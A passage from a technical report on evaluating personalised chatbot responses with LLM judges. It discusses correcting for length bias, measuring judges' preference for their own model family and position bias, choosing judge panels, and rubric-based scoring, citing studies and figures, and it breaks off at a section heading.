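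Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured how much people differ in their preference for longer responses. They analysed ratings from 1 to 100 that 1,396 PRISM participants gave to 29,347 chatbot responses. Among responses to the same prompt, one that was a standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points on average. On a separate scale, adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings, the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people rate longer responses lower.

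The responses had a median length of 57 words and came from 2023 models with a cap on length. Someone who prefers 90 words to 57 may still not want 500, so the share of people who dislike long answers from current models could be much higher.

People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later. Chen and colleagues estimate that asking for shorter answers in every earlier conversation would lower the weight by about 3.5 of the 5.56 points, so even people who always asked may still have rewarded some length. The relative importance that participants gave to general qualities such as creativity and factuality did not predict how much weight they gave length. A persona that lists only such qualities therefore gives a judge little idea of how much the user wants to read.

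In the reverse of the earlier example, the users all want short answers, the personalised responses are one standard deviation shorter than the generic ones, and the judge correctly rewards this, so φ is −1.0. The raw win rate is again 72% and the controlled one 55%, but here the correction removes 17 percentage points that the system gained by giving users the short answers they wanted.

Mixing users makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose half the users want short answers and half want long ones, and the system gives each group the length it wants. Shorter and longer responses then win equally often, so the pooled φ is about zero and the controlled win rate stays at 72%. The system serves each person as well as before, but its score is 17 points higher because the sample contains different people.

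### Keeping the credit that a response has earned

#### A separate coefficient for each preference group

An evaluator can fit separate length coefficients for users who want short answers, users who want detail, and users who have stated no preference. Fitting one for each individual would take far more data than most teams have. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights twice, once from each half of that person's conversations (usually about six in total), and the two sets of estimates barely correlated (0.02 on average across all the features they studied).

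Setting each group's coefficient to zero would still remove the earned credit. The evaluator needs to replace the judge's coefficient with one from the group's own choices:

corrected win rate = logistic(θ + φ_user · tanh(*d* / *s*))

Suppose the length coefficient for the group that wants short answers is −1.0 for the judge and −0.6 for the users. The corrected win rate is then 66%. Ordinary length control would remove 17 percentage points from the system's win rate. This correction removes only the 6 that came from the judge favoring short answers more than the users did.

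This needs choices from real users in every group. The two coefficients are comparable only if the judge and the users are about equally consistent in their choices, since noisier choices shrink every coefficient. A single coefficient also implies that shorter is always better for the first group, so a six-word reply would score highest on length.

#### Distance from the preferred length

Measuring how close each response comes to the length the user wants avoids that last problem:

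closeness = |ln(generic length / preferred length)| − |ln(personalised length / preferred length)|

On a logarithmic scale, a response twice the preferred length is as far off as one half the preferred length. If the nurse prefers about 30 words, A is 0.57 away and D is 0.18 away, so D gains 0.39 over A. The six-word reply "Sleep by day with blinds closed" is 1.61 away and would score worse than A on length.

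Alongside the ordinary length term, the evaluator adds a term to the regression for how close a response is to the user's preferred length, then sets only the ordinary term to zero. This separates the judge's general preference for long or short text from the credit it gives for the right length, but only if the sample includes users with different preferred lengths. If everyone wants short answers, shorter responses are nearly always closer to the preferred length, so the regression can't separate the two effects.

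Finding a user's preferred length is harder, and that length also depends on the question. Chen and colleagues found that people rewarded length more after long prompts and on controversial topics. The nurse might want 30 words about sleep and 200 about a drug interaction.

#### Length as its own criterion

The simplest remedy is to score length separately. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), a benchmark of long-term collaboration with simulated users, states preferences as rules such as "no longer than three sentences", which a short program can check. The evaluator can then delete the length preference from the persona and have the judge score only the content. Ordinary length control suits this content score better than a combined score, because the separate length score already gives credit for brevity.

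But a response can meet a length limit by leaving out something the user needs. In *Remembered as Brief*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite included 88% of decision-critical items without a stored preference for short answers and 70% with one. The share fell from 96% to 89% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 94% to 87% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The models cut optional items more heavily, and the shorter length of the answers accounted for most of the loss of critical items. Length control would therefore not penalize much of this loss, because it estimates how good the answer would have been at full length. The evaluator should check a list of essential points separately and not adjust that result for length.

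For most teams, this third remedy is the best place to start. It doesn't require estimating each group's preferences, and readers can see whether a system's gain came from its content, its length or dropping a warning. Combining the scores into one number still requires weights, which should come from users' choices.

#### Simulated users with random preferences

Spohn and colleagues give their simulated users random preferences, which also makes the regression unnecessary. Their score multiplies the judge's rating of each style by the user's preference for it, which can be positive or negative. If the judge overrates a response's length, the response's score rises for users who want long answers and falls equally for those who want short ones. Spohn and colleagues prove that a response written without information about the user has an expected score of zero, whatever the judge's biases.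 The proof requires preferences to be assigned independently of the users' attributes and prompts, which an evaluator can't do with real people.

### Comparing responses of matched length

Hu and colleagues argue for removing the length difference before the judge sees the responses. Their version of AlpacaEval, AdapAlpaca, has five reference answers to each question, all written by GPT-4, with one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a system's response with the reference answer from the same band.

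Twenty-five people who work in technology voted on the same comparisons as the judge. The table gives GPT-4's win rates under three prompts, including one that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Prompt | Humans, original lengths | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Humans, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
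| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The length-controlled rate differed from the human votes by 24, 7 and 17 points, while the raw rate differed by 3 to 5. These gaps show that a length-controlled score is a poor estimate of which response people prefer as written, which is what a persona-fit score is usually meant to estimate. Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled rate has inherent problems. That is too harsh, because the rate estimates which response would be preferred at equal length, and people voted on responses of different lengths.

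With matched lengths, the judge came within about one point of the human votes for all three prompts. Matching lengths also raised the concise answers' win rate in the human votes from 10.8% to 29.6%, so much of their original disadvantage came from competing with longer text.

For persona fit, the evaluator can also ask the model for a generic response whose length is within about 10% of the personalised one's. Bands of 200 words would be too wide, since A, C and D all fall into the shortest one. Kelley and Riedl already require their personalised and generic responses to be similar in length.

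Comparing only responses of equal length also removes the credit for choosing the right length, so it helps to compare them at their original lengths too. Suppose D wins 75% of the time against the original 53-word generic response and 65% against a 25-word version. The 65% reflects content at equal length. The other 10 points come from the difference in length, and only users can say how much of that advantage they would have given D. Shortening the generic response may also have made its content worse.

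### Measuring length bias when the judge sees a persona

No published study appears to isolate length bias in a judge that has a persona. Kelley and Riedl control for length without measuring its effect, and the judge tests in *Judging the Judges* and by Lukassen and colleagues don't include a user description. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) shows why length bias is hard to separate from the effect of the persona. In its preference pairs, the preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths on average across personas, but the preferred ones were clearly longer for personas of AI professors. The paper suggests that the model used to label the pairs treated professors as wanting as much detail as possible. A judge might treat a persona the same way, which would look like a length bias for some users and not for others.

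A controlled test can separate the effect of padding on a judge's scores from the effect of added information. The evaluator takes one response and makes two longer versions of equal length, one with filler and one with useful details. The judge then scores all three responses for each of three personas: one that asks for short answers, one that asks for detail, and one that says nothing about length. Useful details may raise the score for the persona that asks for detail, but filler shouldn't raise it for any of them. If it does, the evaluator can conclude that the judge is biased without collecting user ratings.

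On real responses, the evaluator needs users' choices as a reference. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. This measure can mislead with personas, because if a group usually chooses the shorter response, a judge that has correctly learned this will be more accurate when users prefer the shorter one. It is safer to compare how often the judge and the users pick the longer response, separately for each preference group. If users who ask for brevity choose the longer response in 30% of comparisons and the judge chooses it for them in 45%, the judge's bias toward longer responses is 15 percentage points.

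## Testing whether the judge favours its own model family

Family preference is the extra support a judge gives to responses from its own model family, beyond what their quality explains. Unlike a bias towards long answers, it depends on both which model is judging and which model wrote the response. Suppose a Qwen model wrote D, the nurse's daytime sleep plan, and a Llama model wrote the generic response A. If a Qwen judge picks D, the plan may have won because it suits the nurse, because it resembles Qwen's own writing, or both.

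Researchers distinguish this from two related biases.

- Self-preference is extra support for text that the judge itself wrote. Family preference also covers text by its siblings, as when one GPT model judges another.
- Preference leakage comes through training data. If a developer trains a Llama model on GPT's outputs, the trained model may pick up habits that a GPT judge rewards.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) covers three kinds of link between the judge and the model that wrote the training data: they are the same model, one descends from the other, or they belong to the same family. In its experiments, judges favoured models trained on data from a related model. The paper describes this bias as harder to detect than previously identified ones. One likely reason is that the trained model's name may not reveal the link.

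### Why a win rate can't reveal the bias

A strong family often wins because its answers are good. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, treat a judge's score as quality plus bias, which gives

P(own response wins) = logistic(quality difference + bias)

The judge's win rate for its own responses reflects only the sum.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the win rate can be. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, while Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own above only 30.2%. But the other judges also ranked Opus's answers best and Qwen's among the worst.

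To test for self-preference, Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer. For each answer, they took the average rank from the other seven judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Opus at 0.97 and Qwen 3.5 122B at 0.73.

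Raw scores can mislead even when judges score the same answers. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. It was probably a strict marker in general. An evaluator who uses single grades therefore needs to adjust for each judge's severity before looking for favouritism.

Judges also ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't isolate the preference for a sibling. That preference can be estimated from their two averages if both weight the eight models equally. Let x be how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than judges from other families do, and let y be the same difference for its sibling's answer. Then (x + y)/2 = 1.27. The other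 average, 1.22, compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with the rankings of all seven other judges, including its sibling, so x − y/7 = 1.22. Solving the two equations gives about 1.4 places for the judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's, so replacing a judge with its sibling would remove little of the bias.

Hiding the models' names does not eliminate self-preference either. The judges in the main test never saw the names, and revealing them on 200 questions slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria left self-preference about the same, at 1.26 places. These results compare the judges only with each other because the physicians had not finished reviewing the answers.

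### The row and column comparisons

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, built an experiment specifically for family preference. They used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge saw its own text, so ordinary self-preference could not affect the results. For 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared every pair of families in both orders:

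194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments

Each comparison's score is the average over the two orders, with a win counting as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A family's support from a judge is its average score over all comparisons with the other three families. Each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2, because one family's win is another's loss.

To see what a comparison of these figures measures, write judge j's support for family c as

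P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is how far family c's average support from all judges lies above or below one half, and γ_jc is the extra support family c gets from judge j. The b terms sum to zero over the families. The γ terms sum to zero over the families for each judge, and over the judges for each family.

The obvious test of family f's judge compares its support for its own family with its average support for the other three. This is a comparison along one row of the table of judges and families. Since the terms sum to zero, the other three families average 0.5 − b_f/3 − γ_ff/3, so

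row difference = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff)

The result still includes the family's general strength, b_f, so a strong family will make its judge look biased and a weak one will hide its judge's bias.

The corrected test stays in one column. It compares the support that family f gets from its own judge with the average support it gets from the other three. That average is 0.5 + b_f − γ_ff/3, so the strength term cancels:

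column difference = (4/3)γ_ff

The table gives both results. The third column and the row differences follow from the rule that each judge's support adds up to 2.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Its judge's average support for other families | Row difference | Average support from other judges | Column difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
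| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

(Rounding explains small mismatches.)

The row method makes Qwen's judge look very biased and Yi's look fair. But the other judges also score Qwen's responses high, at 0.544, and Yi's low, at 0.421. Each family gets 0.076 more from its own judge than from the others, which is the column result. The row method raises Qwen's bias figure by 0.084 because Qwen is strong and lowers Yi's by 0.080 because Yi is weak. Across the four families, the row results correlate at 0.95 with a standard rating of the families' strength, while the column results correlate at −0.24.

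The average column difference, or global lift, is 0.067 (95% interval 0.053 to 0.084), meaning that a family won about 6.7 percentage points more often with its own judge. The lift was positive for each family separately and in all 72 variations of the analysis, which changed choices such as how to treat ties, but its size ranged from 0.039 to 0.231. Removing Qwen's judge cut the lift from 0.067 to 0.037.

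#### What else could produce a lift

Each judge's lift is measured against the other three judges, which have their own favourites. When Qwen's judge gives Qwen extra support, it reduces its support for Llama, Gemma and Yi, so Llama's judge appears to favour Llama even if it is neutral. If each judge's extra support for one family reduces its support for the other three equally, the four lifts imply that Llama's judge favours Llama by only about 0.013, compared with 0.034 in the table. The estimate for Qwen falls less, to 0.060.

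Judges also differ in how often they keep their verdict when the order of the responses changes. A changed verdict counts as a tie, so a judge that often changes its verdict gives every family support close to one half. Qwen's judge kept its verdict most often, so it would have given a strong family like its own more support than the other judges did even without favouritism. A rough adjustment for these differences suggests they account for about 0.02 of Qwen's 0.076.

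To check for remaining differences in quality, Awuni and colleagues had three annotators label 400 pairs of responses without knowing which models wrote them. They excluded one annotator under criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48, and 248 of these had usable verdicts from all four judges. In a regression on this subset, the coefficient for the same-family effect was 0.370 without the human labels and 0.382 with them. If the judges had favoured their own families' responses only because those responses were better, the coefficient should have fallen. However, the labels were noisy, so controlling for them can't remove all the influence of quality.

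### Familiar text and changing verdicts

Models from one family may share training data and writing habits, so a judge may be better at predicting text from its own family. Awuni and colleagues measured this as the average log-probability that a judge assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in a response's first 400 characters. The average was −0.69 for same-family responses and −1.38 for the rest, so tokens in same-family responses were about twice as probable on average.

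Adding this measure to the regression reduced the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a 61% drop. This doesn't show that familiarity caused 61% of the bias, because shared training could make a judge both find a response predictable and agree with its content. Coefficients in this kind of regression can also change for purely mathematical reasons when a variable is added. A causal test would vary how predictable a response is without changing its quality.

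Chen and colleagues came fairly close to such a test by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same style before the judge compared them. When the new style was "attractive", Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. Some bias remained, so the judge may also have favoured its own choice of content. The rewriting may have narrowed real differences in quality too.

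Position bias was a bigger problem in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues. When they swapped the order of the responses, the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 42.1% for the Qwen judge, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

Noise alone can't easily explain why a judge's winner would change more than 50% of the time when the response order is swapped. If a judge picks the response it prefers with probability p in each order, independently, the winner changes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. If a judge instead ignores the content and picks whichever response comes first with probability q, the winner changes with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate of 78.8% fits q = 0.88, as if it chose the first response 88% of the time.

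Averaging both orders removes this effect, but it also hides family preference, because every verdict that changes with the order becomes a tie. Among pairs with the same winner in both orders, the global lift was 0.211, about three times the main figure. Awuni and colleagues rightly don't treat this as the true size of the preference, since these pairs differ from the rest and Qwen's judge produced many more of them than Gemma's. Still, when a judge's verdicts often change with the order, a small measured lift is poor evidence that the judge is fair.

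### Using an outside standard of quality

Awuni and colleagues compare judges with each other. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, compare them with people. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged all the answers on six criteria, such as completeness and correctness. Three trained annotators also rated every answer. The regression, in simplified form, is

judge's score = judge's severity + β · human score + γ · own text + λ · family's text

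The slope β measures how closely a judge's scores follow the human scores. It is fitted separately for each judge to account for differences in how widely judges spread their scores. γ measures a judge's preference for its own responses, and λ measures its preference for responses from other models in its family.

GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own text, but two older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own text down. The Llama judges' lack of family preference is consistent with the small Llama lift that Awuni and colleagues found, though the Llama versions differ.

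The biases were often small in absolute terms. But most answers scored near the top of the scale, and the self-preference of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as large as the 0.02-point gap between the two models. The human reference was also weak on some criteria. Agreement between annotators averaged 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. When human scores don't reflect real differences in quality, those differences can appear as bias in the regression.

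Chen and colleagues replace the human standard with a "gold" judgment, the combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their measure of self-preference is

judge's win rate for its own responses − gold win rate for the same responses

In one comparison between responses from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, the gold win rate for Qwen was 54.5%. Qwen slightly undervalued its own responses as a judge, giving them a win rate of 52.3%. The Llama judge gave Qwen 50.0%, overvaluing Llama's responses by 4.5 points. Without the gold rate, Qwen might seem to have favoured itself, because it scored its own responses higher than the Llama judge did.

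Smaller judges were much more biased, measuring 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. These differences depend partly on how evenly matched the responses are. For example, a bias of 0.5 inside the logistic formula raises a win rate of 50% to 62%, but a win rate of 95% only to 97%.

The gold standard comes from three models, and on 100 pairs it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. Any bias the three models share, such as favouring responses that mention persona attributes, would carry over into the standard. For persona fit, a better standard is the choice of the user for whom the response was written.

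### Proposed corrections

Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated self-preference and family preference from the judge's scores. This is simple, but the estimates vary between criteria and tasks, so a team can't reuse those from a study of general quality. It would have to estimate them from human ratings of persona fit, for the same judge and prompt.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead change the judge's task to comparing two responses on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The response that wins on most of the five criteria wins overall. They tested this on pairs of responses that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. They measured self-preference as the rate at which a judge chose its own response whichever order the two were shown in, minus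 the rate at which it chose another model's response in both orders.

Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average for the four judges that received this treatment. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three judges' bias must have fallen by only about 10–19% on average, depending on how the overall figure was calculated. Two of them were Gemma models, and Google makes both Gemma and Gemini. If Gemini overrated Gemma's responses, the pairs weren't really equal and Gemma's bias was larger than it appeared.

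Before the correction, eight of 20 judges favoured themselves and nine marked themselves down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest negative bias, at −0.229, yet Ansari and colleagues found that the later Claude Sonnet 5 favoured its own answers. The two studies used different methods as well as different versions, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a judge shares the bias of an earlier model with a similar name. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate self-preference from family preference.

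*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects the ratings after judging. Ten judges compare the same responses, and a small neural network adjusts how much each verdict changes a model's Elo rating. The network is trained to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten. Its inputs include how similar each response is to the judge's own answer, so it can discount verdicts that may come from self-preference.

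On a new set of 100 prompts, the spread between judges fell by 63.4%, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. However, the plain average of the ten judges' scores had a correlation of 0.89, so a team that already runs ten judges would do better to average their scores.

Judges can agree more with each other while agreeing less with people. When Zhang and colleagues tested the network without the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with people fell to 0.510. Making judges agree also can't remove a bias that most of them share, such as the inflated ratings of personalised responses in the earlier study with WildChat users.

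### When one model has several roles in a persona evaluation

No published study appears to measure whether judges favour their own model family when scoring persona fit. The studies above test judges on general quality or medical answers, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues deliberately left out very subjective requests. The bias may be larger for persona fit, where a judge has fewer facts to check. There is indirect evidence for this: most of the judges Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested showed more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries.

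Persona evaluations also give the bias more ways to affect scores, because one model may summarise a user's conversations into a persona, write a rubric from it, write the responses and then judge them. If its summary emphasises the details it usually picks out about people, its rubric will reward responses that address those details, and its own responses will tend to do so. A high score may then show only that the model is consistent with itself. Using a different judge would remove the direct self-preference, but that judge would still rely on the first model's description of the user.

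The effect of family preference on the personalisation gain depends on which model wrote the generic response. If a GPT model wrote the personalised response and a Llama model wrote the generic one, a GPT judge's preference for its own family inflates the gain. If the same model wrote both, the judge favours them about equally and most of the effect cancels.

In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash wrote both the chosen and the rejected response in every pair, so ordinary self-preference can't explain why it was also the best judge.

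Gemini may still have some advantage as a judge if it favours one of its two responses more than the other. The rejected response had to leave out the points the user wanted, so the chosen one may be closer to what Gemini would normally write, and therefore more familiar to it. Gemini may also give weight to the same points when writing and when judging. Or it may simply be a good judge. It led the next-best off-the-shelf model by 4 to 5 percentage points on arts and lifestyle questions, but by only 0.6 on society. Ma and colleagues could test these explanations by having models from several families write the pairs, then checking whether each judge is unusually accurate on pairs written by its own family.

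They also used an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, to see which reward models led to better responses from a smaller Qwen model. The judge belongs to the same family as the smaller model, but that model wrote every response. A preference for its own family would therefore have raised all the scores without much effect on the ranking, unless some reward models selected text that was more typical of Qwen.

The column comparison also works for the personalisation gain. Suppose a Qwen system's personalised responses beat its own generic ones 64% of the time with a Qwen judge, and 58% of the time on average with judges from three other families. The 6-point difference is the family preference that the comparison with generic responses did not cancel. It could also reflect a tendency that Qwen has as both writer and judge, such as mentioning the user's attributes when writing and favouring such mentions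 when judging. Repeating the test with empty mentions deleted would show how much that tendency contributes.

### Choosing a panel of judges

A panel limits the influence of any one judge, but its composition still affects the result. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of judges from four model families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates. The winner differed in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference doesn't account for all of these differences, since any change of judges will alter some close decisions.

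Adding judges to a panel helps less if they make the same mistakes. Awuni and colleagues cite work by Kohli in which nine judges amounted to about two effective votes.

1. List every model that wrote a response, a persona summary, a rubric or training data for any of the systems. A fine-tuned model belongs to the family of the model it started from, and it also has a link to whichever model wrote its training data.
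2. Choose at least three judges from different families that aren't on the list. If every strong family is competing, judge each pair only with families that wrote neither response. If that leaves too few judges, give each competing family one judge. Their preferences then largely offset each other, though not completely, because some families favour themselves more than others.
3. Test each judge on a sample in both orders. Replace any judge whose winner changes in more than half of the pairs, and any that often picks the worse response when the difference is obvious. Yang and colleagues required 80% accuracy on such pairs. This also removes judges that seem fair only because they choose at random.
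4. Run a pilot in which every judge compares every system on the same questions, and calculate the column differences. With 194 prompts, Awuni and colleagues estimated each family's lift to within about 0.03, so a pilot of that size would miss smaller preferences. Leakage may appear here as unusual support from a judge with no obvious connection to the system.
5. Report each judge's result separately, and recalculate the panel's result with each judge removed in turn.

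Suppose three judges give a personalised system win rates of 49%, 50% and 51%. A fourth, from the model family that generated the system's training data, gives it 62%. The panel's average is 53%, but without the fourth judge it is 50%, which means no gain.

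## Choosing a scoring method that resists these biases

A panel of judges from neutral model families will still overrate response B if they all give credit for the word "nurse". To prevent that, the evaluator has to change how the judges score. A rubric splits the holistic score into separate checks. A persona swap also scores each response under other users' personas. Randomised preferences make a judge's general likes and dislikes cancel out, and extra training teaches a judge to resist biases its trainers already know about. These methods remove different biases, and a team can combine them.

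### Scoring against a rubric

When a judge gives one overall rating, it also decides what counts towards that rating. With a rubric, the judge checks named criteria one at a time, so a friendly opening should earn points only if a criterion concerns tone.

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, built 10,000 test cases for this kind of scoring by pairing model-written personas with problems from ten benchmarks, which range from mathematics to social reasoning. For each case, a model picked the few attributes that should affect the answer, such as the amount of jargon or empathy. It also set the level this user wants and how much each attribute matters. The settings vary with the problem, because the same person may want technical terms when studying for an exam and plain words in a medical emergency. A judge then grades the response on each attribute, up to 5, and the score is

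Σ w_j · g_j

where g_j is the grade on attribute j and w_j is its weight. The weights add up to 1.

Whether this helps depends largely on the criteria. The two rubrics below are for the night-shift nurse, with invented grades for three responses. A is the generic response, B adds only "As a nurse and a runner", and D is the daytime sleep plan.

| Rubric | Criterion | Weight | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
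| Based on her needs | The plan works for someone who sleeps by day | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| | It puts exercise at a sensible time for her | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| | It is short | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| | Total | | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Copied from her persona | It suits a nurse on night shifts | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| | It suits a marathon runner | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| | It is short | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| | Total | | 2.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

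The second rubric only repeats the persona, so the judge can still match words and prefer B. The first specifies what the advice has to do, so you can also hide the persona from the judge. The judge then doesn't know the user is a nurse and can't reward B for mentioning it.

#### What the PREFDISCO scores show

Li and colleagues scored 21 models under three conditions. In the baseline, the model saw only the problem. In the "discovery" condition it could ask the simulated user up to five questions before answering, and in the "oracle" condition it received the user's full preferences. They report how much of the possible improvement the questions achieved:

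100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

In 61 of 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29.0%), the attempt to personalise produced a worse fit than a generic answer. Models asked only about one and a half questions on average. The number of negative results is mildly encouraging for rubrics, because a judge that rewarded any attempt at personalisation would rarely produce so many. It isn't a direct test, because nobody scored the same responses with a holistic judge.

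The formula can also make small differences look large. If the baseline scores 3.0 and discovery scores 2.9, the result is −10 when the oracle scores 4.0 but −50 when it scores 3.2. OpenAI's o3 got −50.4 on one logic benchmark, and we can't tell from that number alone how much worse its answers were. Evaluators who borrow the formula should also report the raw scores.

The weakest step is probably choosing the attributes. Three people who judged which attributes were relevant in 20 of the scenarios agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.463. The study with WildChat users also found that models tend to consider far more attributes relevant than people do. If a model puts "connects the answer to nursing" on the rubric for a question about music theory, the judge will mark down every response that sensibly leaves nursing out.

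#### Learning the criteria from a user's history

In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a method called PARL to train a model to write the rubric from the user's past writing. They used Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines.

1. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reads up to ten of the user's recent texts and proposes criteria, each covering a single trait.
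2. A filter drops every criterion that any of those texts fails, so that a quirk of one review doesn't become a rule.
3. In training, a judge applies the surviving criteria to another text by the same user and to several models' attempts at the same task. The rubric writer earns a high reward only if the user's own text scores higher than every attempt.

The reward in the third step contains the product

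Π σ(20 · (S_user − S_model))

where S is a text's score on the rubric from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function. Suppose there are five model attempts and the user's text beats each by 0.1. Each factor is then 0.88 and the product is 0.53. If one attempt draws level with the user's text, its factor falls to 0.5 and the product to 0.30. One good imitation is therefore expensive, which pushes the rubric writer towards criteria that imitators miss.

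The table gives the share of texts that met every criterion in the user's rubric. The untrained rubric writer is a much larger Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and the trained one is the main version of PARL.

| Task | Rubric writer | User's own text | Best model imitation | Model with no user history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | untrained | 79.4% | 78.7% | 25.6% |
| | trained | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
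| Reddit posts | untrained | 84.0% | 83.6% | 37.1% |
| | trained | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | untrained | 76.5% | 78.7% | 63.6% |
| | trained | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The trained rubrics scored the user's own text highest on all three tasks, but only 2 to 8 points above the best imitation. The untrained model failed to produce a usable rubric for about one in six users.

A high pass rate for the user's own text doesn't show that a rubric can distinguish it from other text. When Qiu and colleagues trained their rubric writer without the comparison with model attempts, it produced about ten criteria per Amazon user, and essentially every review passed all of them, regardless of who or what wrote it. An evaluator should therefore always test a rubric on some responses that ought to fail.

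#### How a holistic judge treated users' own writing

Qiu and colleagues also gave the 235-billion-parameter model the same user histories and asked for a single rating from 1 to 5. Its ratings were reasonable on Amazon reviews. On Reddit posts it rated some generic model outputs above what the user had written, and on headlines its ratings followed no clear pattern. If a judge can't recognise a person's writing after seeing ten samples of it, its holistic score is weak evidence of how well a response matches that person's style.

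The comparison with PARL is lopsided, though, because the rubric writer was trained on these three tasks, against outputs from several systems that later appeared in the test, and the holistic judge was not. The untrained rubrics are a fairer comparison. They beat the best imitation by less than one point on two tasks and lost on the third, so training seems to have contributed at least as much as splitting the score into criteria did.

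Every competing text in the table came from a model, so the rubric writer could also have earned some of its reward with criteria that describe human writing in general rather than the particular user's. On Amazon reviews, the best imitation outscored the user's own text by 1.8 points when the rubric writer had no past texts, but the user's text led by 0.2 with five past texts and by 2.6 with ten. This suggests that general criteria aren't the full explanation, though another customer's reviews might have helped just as much. Scoring one user's reviews with another user's rubric would settle the question.

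A user who writes rambling reviews may still want crisp answers from an assistant, so the responses they rated high and low would be better evidence of their preferences than their own writing. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has shown that the weights matter as much as the criteria, since its judge combined sensible criteria badly.

A scoring method can also record the judge's uncertainty. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of role-playing systems, prompts the judge with a description of how one user evaluates replies. The judge is instructed not to add other preferences or assess general writing quality, and to give a probability for each rating from 1 to 5. The score is the average rating, weighted by those probabilities. If the persona contains nothing useful, the judge can spread its probabilities widely, and the evaluator can see that spread.

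#### Family preference under a rubric

Rubrics don't stop a judge from favouring models from its own family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined judges on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with a rubric for each conversation. Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models, and one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or for other Llama models.

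The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. This is a good reason to write criteria like "gives a latest time for coffee" rather than "understands the demands of her job", which leaves the judge as much room for favouritism as a holistic score does.

### Swapping the persona

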